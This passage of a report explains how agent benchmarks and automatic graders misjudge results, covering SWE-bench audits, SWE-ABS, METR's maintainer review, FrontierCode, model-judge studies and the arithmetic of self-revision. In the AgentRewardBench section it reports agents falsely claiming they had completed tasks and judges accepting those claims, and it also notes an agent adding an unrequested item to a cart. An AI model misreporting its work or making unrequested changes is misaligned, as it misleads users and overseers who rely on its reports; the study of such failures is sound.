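OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types. Some tests were too strict about details of the code. Some prompts left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer. Other prompts pointed the agent toward the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests had low coverage, meaning they checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

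OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. If every broken task were impossible, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agent-assisted count and 65.9% by the engineers' count. A score of 80.3% is above both limits, so some of the tasks counted as broken can still be passed.

But a broken task may also be too easy. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. The agent-assisted review left 531 tasks not judged broken, so at least 56 of those passes must have been on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 105.

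Low coverage can't explain all of these passes, because the engineers named it as the main problem in only about 69 tasks. At least 36 of the 105 passes therefore came from tasks where they saw a different main problem. A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code or reproduce it from training data. OpenAI counts a task as broken when its test results are unreliable, and unreliable tests will still pass some solutions. The earlier audit had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though it was less frequent and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete official fix word for word.

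Some of the broken tasks lower the 80.3% score and others raise it, and OpenAI's counts don't show by how much. Adding or subtracting 30 points therefore wouldn't correct the score.

### Making the tests harder to fool

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined tasks that a model often failed, while Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, examined solutions that had passed. They collected the 11,041 passing patches (sets of code changes) from the 30 agents ranked highest on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025. They then wrote stronger tests and ran the patches against them.

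The method has two stages:

1. A language model reads the task description, the official fix and the existing tests, and writes more tests. Software traces which lines of the program the fix affects, and the model adds tests for lines that no test has run yet.
2. The model writes faulty versions of the official fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is really wrong. If a wrong version also gets past the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it.

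The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. If the new verdicts are correct, the original tests had a precision of about 0.80 on these agents' work. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. On 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one previously accepted patch failed.

One task is to change how a program passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, so the official fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. They failed when the new test used a number.

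This example also shows how tests based on an official fix can require too much. The fix includes choices that another good programmer might make differently. Yu and colleagues don't mention passwords that aren't text in their summary of the task. The requirement is reasonable for anyone who knows the receiving function, but an agent has to infer it. If that inference were slightly less reasonable, this would be the kind of test that OpenAI's engineers counted as faulty.

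To limit the problem, a model looks for tests that copy details of the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general. The second stage also creates correct alternatives to the official fix and loosens any test that rejects them. A manual inspection of all 500 tasks still found 53 with tests tied to the official fix. Yu and colleagues rewrote those tests before calculating the 19.8%. When they left out the 53 tasks instead, the number of rejected patches fell to 1,683, or 15.2%, so most of the result doesn't depend on the repairs.

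The researchers also read 100 of the rejected patches. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. This supports the claim that many accepted patches are faulty. But the team that built the tests also judged the patches, and nobody outside it labelled all 2,184. If another researcher uses these verdicts as labels, for example to test AI reviewers, any remaining errors will carry over into that work.

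The number of faults found depends heavily on how thorough the search is. An earlier method called UTBoost, also based on tests written by a language model, affected only 10 of the 500 tasks for the same 30 agents and lowered their scores by 0.7 points on average, compared with 14.6 for SWE-ABS. The average drop was 16.5 points on a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which are much harder for agents, so a difficult benchmark can still have weak tests.

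### Would the maintainers accept the work?

Tests can't establish whether a project would want a patch. The project's maintainers, the developers who review proposed changes, decide which ones to merge into the official version. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study for which it asked maintainers to make that decision.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by agents based on five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked on GitHub, where such reviews normally happen, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their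 reviews highly.

The reviewers weren't told which patches came from AI, and METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. This blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might recognise an old change to the project or a pattern typical of AI-written code.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had once been good enough to merge, which shows how much such decisions vary between people and over time. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

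After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the rate given by the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The adjustment rests on only 47 patches, which gives the 68% an approximate 95% interval of 55% to 81%. Dividing a raw acceptance rate of 34% by those two limits gives 62% and 42%. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. Even so, some gap is very likely, because it appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, which had only one reviewer.

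The maintainers rejected patches that didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality. Better tests could catch only the first two problems. A patch can work correctly and still ignore the project's conventions or contain needless code. This helps explain why maintainers rejected a larger share of patches than SWE-ABS did, although the two studies also covered different agents and tasks. Some of METR's gap therefore comes from maintainers using a stricter definition of success than the tests do.

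METR also looked at false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of the tasks have faults, most of which cause correct work to fail. METR hadn't chosen the patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. The two studies also measured different things, since an unfair test still gives the right verdict when it rejects a bad patch.

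The agents in METR's study had one attempt and couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually do. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that normally run on each proposed change, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model dated from late 2025, so the 24-point figure may not apply to models from late 2026.

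The evidence that acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than test scores is weak. The difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the question METR had asked. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed what a patch needs to be merged.

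Some of these criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. The grader combines several methods:

- Ordinary tests check whether the patch solves the problem. Where correct solutions can look very different, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and wording the agent used.
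- The agent's own tests must fail on the original, faulty program. A test that passes there hasn't captured the fault.
- A scope check limits which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add.
- A model judge assesses qualities such as readability.

These methods address both kinds of error found in the SWE-bench audits. Adapting the tests should reduce false fails caused by a missing function name. To find false passes, each task's author tries to get a good score with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If that solution fails, the criteria are too rigid.

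The maintainers' standards can be demanding. One task requires a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was the same, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Another maintainer might have accepted the patch and asked for a small correction.

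Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026) announced a harder version of the benchmark, with tasks from 55% more projects and 43% more blockers. It adds criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing the same fault in a second place that the prompt doesn't mention. The reviewers also paid more attention to the official fixes, which sometimes had subtle faults. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged.

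At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, followed by Grok 4.7 with 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon with 26.3%. On version 1.1, the same four models had scored within about seven points of each other. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in the company's comparison. The score averages partial scores with zeros, and the grader applies criteria that maintainers wrote beforehand, without a maintainer reading each patch. The 49.1% is therefore not the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

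Outsiders can't easily check how well those criteria predict real decisions. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but elsewhere they use the same 81% for false positives and false negatives combined. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so other groups can't audit them the way researchers audited SWE-bench. Epoch AI's entry on the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, carries the label "Not enough info".

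### What an audit can and cannot show

Auditors can prove that a particular task is faulty. For example, anyone who reads the `get_annotation` test can confirm that it rejects correct work. Estimating how common such faults are is harder, because the estimate depends on which tasks or runs the auditors choose.

A developer who wants to correct a benchmark's success rate needs to audit samples of both failures and passes, because failures mostly reveal tests that are too strict and passes reveal tests that are too lenient. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two model judges decide whether each failure was the agent's fault, a grader's mistake or the result of a broken task, or whether there is too little evidence to tell. This design can estimate the share of failures that are false, but not the share of passes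 that are.

Checking every task avoids this selection, but usually only a machine can do it on a large scale. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of them. The share was 13% in mathematics, 14% in coding, 21% in tests of agents and tool use, and 42% in both medicine and safety.

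The auditing agent makes mistakes too. People who checked 56 of the major faults it had reported fully agreed with 73% of them and at least partly agreed with 91%. If those rates held for all the tasks, about 19–23% of the tasks would have real major faults that the agent flagged, not counting any faults it missed. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, a version of the agent found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had independently decided to fix, or 17 counting partial matches.

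The results also depend on what the auditor can see. Wang and colleagues ran their auditing agent on eight benchmarks, once with only the task files and once with recorded runs as well. On average, only 53% of the major faults it identified with the recorded runs also counted as major when it had only the files. Some faults, such as a missing program or a changed environment, appear only when an agent tries to do the task.

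Confirming that a task is faulty doesn't show how large the error in the score is. When Wang and colleagues left out the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some of that rise is expected, because removing tasks that are hard for agents raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty. Finding out how many verdicts were wrong requires labelling the runs themselves.

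*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that auditors found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific programming tasks. The people who built the benchmark confirmed all 12, but the auditors may have missed others.

A benchmark can change after an audit, because tasks that use live web services can become easier or harder. The November audit in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) classifies defects in 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. It uses one agent to collect evidence and a second to judge it, because in pilot runs the judging agent alone didn't reliably notice tasks that had drifted. A public task can also enter the next model's training data, and that model's score will then overstate how well it handles new problems, even if the test itself is perfect.

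## How well automatic graders match human labels

To find out how often automatic graders are wrong, several teams since 2025 have collected recorded agent runs, asked people to mark each one a success or a failure, and compared those labels with the verdicts of model judges.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic graders with human labels for web agents. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, on tasks such as online shopping and updating schedules in office software. None of the 12 model judges reached a precision of 70%, so the experts had labelled more than 30% of the runs each judge passed as failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 84% but found only 56% of the successes. In one case the expected answer was "Acadia National Park", and the rule rejected an agent that gave it in a full sentence.

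Such errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, the experts' labels gave success rates of 42% for GPT-4o and 33% for Qwen2.5-VL. The rules gave 26% and 30%, and a judge based on GPT-4o gave 50% and 53%. The rules were too strict and the judge was too lenient, but both ranked Qwen2.5-VL, the weaker agent, higher.

Lù and colleagues traced some of the false passes to judges that accepted the agent's own account. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated this claim. These judges used models from early 2025 or before, so the 70% figure is an outdated limit on what judges can do.

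### The Universal Verifier

In April 2026 Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase published the Universal Verifier, a model judge for agents that operate a web browser. It checks the agent's statements against the screenshots. Its main steps are:

1. A model writes the criteria from the task alone, without access to the run. In early versions a single model call both wrote and scored the criteria, and the model tended to choose ones that the agent had already met.
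2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the verifier keeps the few highest-rated ones for each. Evidence from the middle of a long run therefore counts even if the last page doesn't show it.
3. The verifier scores the criteria first from the record of the agent's actions and then again with the selected screenshots, which take precedence. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%.
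4. A separate pass looks for lasting changes that the user didn't request. One user only wanted to compare shipping costs for a coolant sensor, and the agent added the sensor to the cart.
5. The points produce the process score. The verifier then judges the outcome separately, by asking whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Such a user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying an extra warranty.

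All this takes many model calls. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65.

Rosset and colleagues credit better criteria with about half of the improvement in kappa during development. When writing criteria, models often add requirements that nobody stated. One user asked for a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early rubric also required ticket prices and web links, so the run earned 5 of 9 points and failed. With the revised rubric, it earned 5 of 6 and passed.

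### Results on two sets of labelled runs

The team tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of runs by Fara-7B, a small model that operates a browser. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs. Outside annotators managed by Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two people on most runs.

The comparison included two older judges. The WebVoyager judge gives a model the screenshots and the agent's final answer in one prompt. WebJudge first extracts the key points of the task and picks out relevant screenshots. The figures below are for outcome verdicts and list the in-house result before the outside one.

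| Judge and its model | Kappa | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 0.22 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.12 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.12 |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, but it rejects about a third of successful ones. On the outside runs, the two older judges rejected far fewer successful runs.

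The in-house result probably overstates how well the verifier matches human labels, because its designer ran 32 experiments over three weeks and used agreement with the labels on these same 140 runs to decide what to keep. Judges can also do much worse on new runs than in their first test. The WebVoyager judge agreed with people on 85% of 300 tasks in its first test, with a kappa of 0.70, although that test used a different judge model, agent and set of tasks.

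Another weakness of the outside result is that its kappa of 0.58 comes from labels the annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning. They had first judged each run without seeing the verifier's output. Against those blind labels, kappa was 0.39, the verifier rejected 62% of the runs that people had called successes, and its false-pass rate was 0.05. The table's comparison with the older judges also uses the second set of labels, which favours the Universal Verifier because those labels had moved toward its verdicts.

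This also affects the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. On outcomes, the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.57 before they saw the verifier's output. The verifier's kappa of 0.58 is about the same, but its kappa with the blind labels was only 0.39. The claim holds up better for process scores, where the verifier's kappa with the blind labels was 0.43 and the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.36 or 0.45, depending on the measure.

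Agreement with blind labels can be much higher in other settings. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes a judge for agents that use both a graphical interface and typed commands in 16 applications. Three annotators rescored the agents' runs without knowing the judge's scores. They rated 475 of 480 accepted runs as full successes and the other five as partial successes. They also rated 25 of 480 rejected runs as full successes. After weighting for how often the judge accepts a run, kappa was 0.94.

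### Why the annotators changed their minds

After seeing the verifier's reasoning, the outside annotators changed about 17% of their outcome verdicts. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure. The published error rates imply that the annotators labelled roughly 28% of the runs successes before seeing the reasoning and 16% after, while the verifier passed about 14%.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. In one run, an agent found a list of neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn but never gave it to the user. In another, the user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, but the search results still showed a cheaper one than the agent chose. The annotator had first given too much credit because the agent's approach looked sound. Both faults are easy to confirm once pointed out.

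The other possible explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a judgement already seen. The annotators read a detailed argument for one verdict and then said whether they agreed with it. If the argument was wrong but plausible, some may have agreed with it anyway. Rosset and colleagues didn't test for this. They could have shown some annotators a false verdict with convincing reasons, or asked others to look again without seeing a verdict. The blind labels probably contain too many successes, and the later ones may contain too few.

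*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* keeps human and model judgments separate. Its two model judges don't see each other's answers. Two groups of people then independently label the 74 runs on which the models disagree and 30 on which they agree, and a majority vote settles disagreements. This protects the labels from anchoring, but it doesn't help if nobody notices a fault.

### When people disagree about success

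Annotators disagree partly because tasks leave room for interpretation. If a user asks an agent to book a table through Resy and the agent uses OpenTable, one person may accept the booking and another may not. On the Browserbase runs, the two annotators gave the same blind outcome verdict 80% of the time. In AgentRewardBench, annotators agreed 89% of the time, although only one agent's WebArena runs had a second annotator.

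Explaining a failure is harder than recognising one. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and a model marked which of 17 kinds of error occurred in each of 42 runs on reasoning tasks. The model agreed with the people on 88% of these decisions, but most kinds of error are absent from any given run, so much of that agreement could arise by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.54. The two people agreed with each other about as well.

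Labels that experts have agreed on can still be wrong. An expert in Rosset and colleagues' study reread 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the original annotators had labelled successes, and disputed 8 of those labels. In one of the disputed runs, the agent was asked to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot.

The paper reports 8 disputed runs out of 30 as a false-positive rate of 27%, but the 30 are runs labelled successful, whereas a false-positive rate is a share of the runs that actually failed. With only 30 runs, the 95% interval for the disputed share is roughly 14% to 44%. One expert did the rereading, using the team's own guidelines. If the disputes are justified, AgentRewardBench rewards judges for passing some bad runs and penalises stricter judges for rejecting them.

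### How much the judge changes the score

Rosset and colleagues also used the verifier to regrade runs on three public benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own, or native, judge.

| Benchmark | Fara-7B, native judge | Fara-7B, Universal Verifier | GPT-5, native judge | GPT-5, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.6% | 37.9% | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% | 15.8% | 62.0% | 48.6% |
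| WebTailBench | 39.6% | 23.2% | 62.5% | 39.9% |

Replacing WebVoyager's native judge with a stricter one halves Fara-7B's score and widens its gap with GPT-5 from 16 points to 33. The native judge misses many failures, which inflates Fara-7B's score more than GPT-5's because Fara-7B fails more often.

The verifier rejects many good runs, so 37.9% isn't Fara-7B's true success rate either. Correcting it with the error rates from the in-house set gives about 55%, but using those from the blind outside labels gives almost 100%, which is not believable. At least some of these error rates evidently don't apply to WebVoyager's tasks, and settling the figure would require labelling a sample of Fara-7B's runs on them.

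### Better models and better procedures

Upgrading only the underlying model made the older judges stricter but not much more accurate. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager judge, its false-pass rate on the in-house runs fell from 0.45 to 0.10, but its false-fail rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. Its kappa rose only from 0.31 to 0.43. The same change lowered WebJudge's kappa on those runs from 0.44 to 0.33.

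The team concludes that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, but another of the team's experiments supports only part of that conclusion. With GPT-4o doing all the work, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.53, well above the WebVoyager judge's 0.31 with the same model, but it also passed 36% of failed runs. The near-zero false-pass rate therefore depends on GPT-5.2 as well as on the design. GPT-5.2 was the strictest model but not the most accurate. When GPT-5.1 scored the criteria that GPT-5.2 had written, kappa rose to 0.74, with a false-pass rate of 12%.

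In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from elaborate procedures. They collected 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones, covering 59 apps. Two to four annotators labelled each run, and pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time. The researchers combined each of six judging methods with each of five models, and the resulting 30 judges were 76% to 91% accurate.

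The most accurate grader simply gives a model up to 48 screenshots in order, the action taken at each step and a short set of instructions. It was clearly more accurate in 15 of 25 comparisons with the other methods using the same model, and clearly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it was right 90.8% of the time and used about 3,500 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per run. WebJudge was right 87.6% of the time with the same model and used 20 times as many tokens.

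The two studies may be compatible. Only 12 of the 931 phone runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the simple judge usually received the whole run. Choosing the right screenshots matters more when a run is too long for one prompt. Wang, Gu and colleagues didn't test the Universal Verifier, so its performance on their runs is unknown.

Developers sometimes try to improve a model judge by making its rubric clearer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this on text such as summaries and health advice, without using human labels to guide the rubric changes. The clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with each other, but no more with people. Agreement among several judges is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

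### An agent that designs a judge

Rosset and colleagues also had an AI agent try to design the verifier. They deleted all of the verifier's prompts, roughly 2,000 lines, but kept the program code. They then gave the general design principles to the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent repeatedly edited the prompts and measured kappa on the in-house runs. The system undid any change that raised the false-pass rate.

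The agent reached a kappa of around 0.55 in about a day, while the human designer had reached about 0.7 in three weeks. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to deal with individual errors. The designer drew more general lessons from errors, such as separating trivial faults from serious ones, and these lessons produced the largest gains.

When the agent started from the designer's finished prompts, it beat the designer's best result. Its most useful change was to pass the rubric score to the final outcome judgement. If a run had earned at least 95% of the points, the verifier had to identify a specific serious fault before it could fail the run. The size of the improvement is uncertain because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with unchanged prompts, and because each tested change gave the agent another chance to fit those 140 runs.

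### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the phone runs that at least four of five methods had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 were false fails, often because the judges relied on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 were false passes, where the judges overlooked conditions, such as a request for the nearest car park, or accepted half-finished work.

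Across the 30 judges, precision had no correlation with how closely a judge's ranking of agents matched the human ranking. A judge can get high precision by passing only the most obvious successes, and an agent whose successes are less obvious will then rank too low. F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking quality. The researchers measured F1 and ranking quality on the same runs, so the correlation may be weaker on new ones.

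Combining verdicts lets a developer choose how strict to be. With GPT-5-mini, requiring at least three of the six methods to pass a run gave 90% precision and 93% recall. Requiring five raised precision to 95% but cut recall to 67%.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test for agents that use tools and images, uses a deliberately strict judge. On 100 runs, the judge passed only 2 of the 56 that most annotators had labelled failures, so the reported success rates are more likely too low than too high. A second judge, which checks the user's side of the conversation, agreed with a human annotator in 77 of 100 cases, but 90 of the labels were passes, so its kappa was only 0.14.

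### From single criteria to whole tasks

Many judges now grade a long list of criteria, and developers often report how accurate the judge is on each one. The MKA benchmark of professional tasks, published in November 2026, for example, uses an agent based on GPT-6 Luna as its judge. The agent opens the finished files, looks at the pages and runs code to inspect details such as spreadsheet formulas. Singh and colleagues had three experts independently grade one piece of work from each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced it. The experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of verdicts, because most criteria concern checkable facts such as a calculated value.

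The judge was wrong on 3.8% of criteria, with false passes on 2.4% and false fails on 1.4%. The experts had failed only about a third of the criteria, so the gap is wider when each error is measured as a share of its own group. The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria the experts had failed and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. The study concentrated on important criteria and left out some that the work easily passed, so these figures may not hold for a complete rubric.

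A typical MKA task has 71 criteria. If a task counted as a success only when it passed all of them, and the judge had an independent 2.1% chance of wrongly failing each one, the judge would reject 78% of perfect work (1 − 0.979⁷¹ ≈ 0.78). MKA's partial-credit score avoids this problem, because one mistake moves it only slightly and false passes partly cancel false fails. The judge's task scores correlated at 0.97 with the experts' scores.

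A grader's errors cancel out in the average score only if they go in both directions. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a judge that graded the whole run made 79 false passes and 69 false fails on individual criteria. A judge that graded step by step made 188 false passes and gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people.

Real errors are also not independent. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests whether agents that operate computers can recover from an earlier mistake. Each run has about 18 criteria and must meet all of them to pass. People and a model judge agreed on 90.5% of 4,390 criteria. Each passed 29 of 245 runs, but only 22 runs were passed by both.

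| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| **Judge: fail** | 7 | 209 | 216 |
| **Total** | 29 | 216 | 245 |

The judge agreed with human labels on 94% of whole runs, which is higher than its agreement on single criteria. Most failed runs miss several criteria, so one grading mistake usually leaves the verdict unchanged. But precision and recall were both only 76%. About a quarter of the runs the judge passed were failures, even though its overall success rate matched the human one at 11.8%.

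If the judge's mistakes had been independent and equally common in every run, it would have agreed with people on all 18 or so criteria in about 17% of the successful runs. It did so in 76% of them, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in other runs. The 78% rejection rate calculated for MKA may therefore be too high. Accuracy per criterion doesn't determine accuracy on whole tasks, so a developer who needs verdicts on whole tasks has to measure the judge's accuracy on whole tasks.

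### Finding the answer before grading it

Some graders fail before they get to judge anything. Zheng and Hsu studied LAMBDA, an agent system for data analysis, on 153 questions that each have one correct number. A human reviewer found that LAMBDA had answered 72 of them correctly, or 47%. Three automatic methods graded the same work:

| Method | Correct answers found | Recall | Success rate it reports |
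|---|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the output | 19 | 26% | 12% |
| Search near words from the question | 62 | 86% | 41% |
| Add a language model that reads the full output | 70 | 97% | 46% |

None of the methods passed a wrong answer. The large differences between them come from how well they find the answer in a long output. In one case, LAMBDA correctly calculated a probability of 0.61 and then printed the first rows of a table with 55 columns. Instead of 0.61, the keyword method picked out a 2 from the program code, which set the number of decimal places, and marked the answer wrong.

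How the agent presented its answers mattered as much as the grader. LAMBDA usually ends with suggestions for further analysis, which help in a conversation but add irrelevant numbers. When an answer was missing or unclear, the researchers' software asked LAMBDA to reply with only the number. Without these reminders, even the language-model grader's recall was only 35%. Repeating the original question in the reminder made no difference, which suggests that LAMBDA had usually kept track of the analysis and only needed to be told how to report the result.

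The 97% figure depends on one annotator, who could see the automatic grades during a first check of short excerpts, then read the full record of every task before assigning the final label. Anchoring is less of a concern here than for web tasks, because an answer counted as correct only if it was within 3% of a known number. But the automatic grades could still have influenced the hardest part of the annotator's job, which was deciding which number to treat as LAMBDA's answer.

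## When a second pass raises or lowers accuracy

Suppose the refund agent reviews and revises each draft once before any refund is paid, and staff label every draft before and after the revision. The effect on accuracy depends on what share of the wrong drafts the revision fixes, what share of the right ones it spoils, and how many of each there were before revision.

### Four possible outcomes

Revision can make a wrong draft right, make a right draft wrong, leave a right draft right or leave a wrong draft wrong. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right. The *corruption rate*, γ, is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. If c = 0.40 and γ = 0.05, two agents with different starting accuracy get the following results on 100 requests.

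| | Agent at 60% | Agent at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 16 | 2 |
| Right, then wrong | 3 | 4.75 |
| Right both times | 57 | 90.25 |
| Wrong both times | 24 | 3 |
| **Accuracy after revision** | **73%** | **92.25%** |

The same revision adds 13 points for one agent and costs the other 2.75. If p₀ is the accuracy before revision, the gain comes from the 1 − p₀ of drafts that were wrong, and the loss comes from the p₀ that were right:

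change in accuracy = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this is exact accounting for any set of cases, as long as the same cases and the same success rule apply before and after. The change is positive when

c > γ × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

The multiplier p₀ / (1 − p₀) is the number of right drafts for every wrong one. It is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A 95% agent with γ = 0.05 would have to fix more than 95% of its errors to gain anything. If γ were above 1/19, or about 5.3%, even fixing all of them wouldn't be enough. Solving for p₀ gives the break-even accuracy, c / (c + γ), which is 88.9% in the shop's example. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently derived the same condition and use it to decide when an agent should keep revising.

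Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to work out what share of wrong answers were fixed and what share of right answers were spoiled. Reitich couldn't tell from the totals that Huang and colleagues published for one experiment whether the revision had fixed none of the nine wrong answers, all of them, or some number in between. Shares of all cases can also mislead. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 9% of all its answers on one exam from right to wrong, which was 27% of the answers that had been right.

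Reitich's own experiments show how different the rates can be. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each answered the same 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt.

| | Llama, shown Mistral's solutions | Mistral, shown Llama's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 32 of 81 (c = 0.40) | 263 of 327 (c = 0.80) |
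| Right answers spoiled | 114 of 419 (γ = 0.27) | 10 of 173 (γ = 0.06) |
| Accuracy after | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Llama had only 81 wrong answers, so fixing all of them wouldn't have made up for the 114 right answers it lost. Mistral ended up close to Llama's original accuracy, perhaps because it mostly adopted Llama's answers, though the counts alone aren't enough to confirm that. Neither experiment tested self-review, because the new material came from another model and the prompt didn't ask for a critique. The net effect of self-review is calculated the same way, as the number of wrong answers fixed minus the number of right answers lost.

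### Repeating the revision

If c and γ stay the same from round to round, the agent that starts at 60% reaches 73.0%, then 80.2%, then 84.1%. Each round starts from the accuracy that the last one left:

new accuracy = old accuracy × (1 − γ) + (1 − old accuracy) × c

The gains shrink because each round leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct drafts to spoil. Accuracy approaches the break-even point, c / (c + γ), or 88.9%. The 95% agent falls towards the same figure. At that level, each round still fixes about 4.4 drafts per 100 and spoils another 4.4, so a customer's refund can go from right to wrong even though average accuracy stays the same.

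The distance to the limit shrinks by a constant factor, 1 − c − γ, which is 0.55 here. After t rounds:

accuracy = limit − (1 − c − γ)ᵗ × (limit − p₀)

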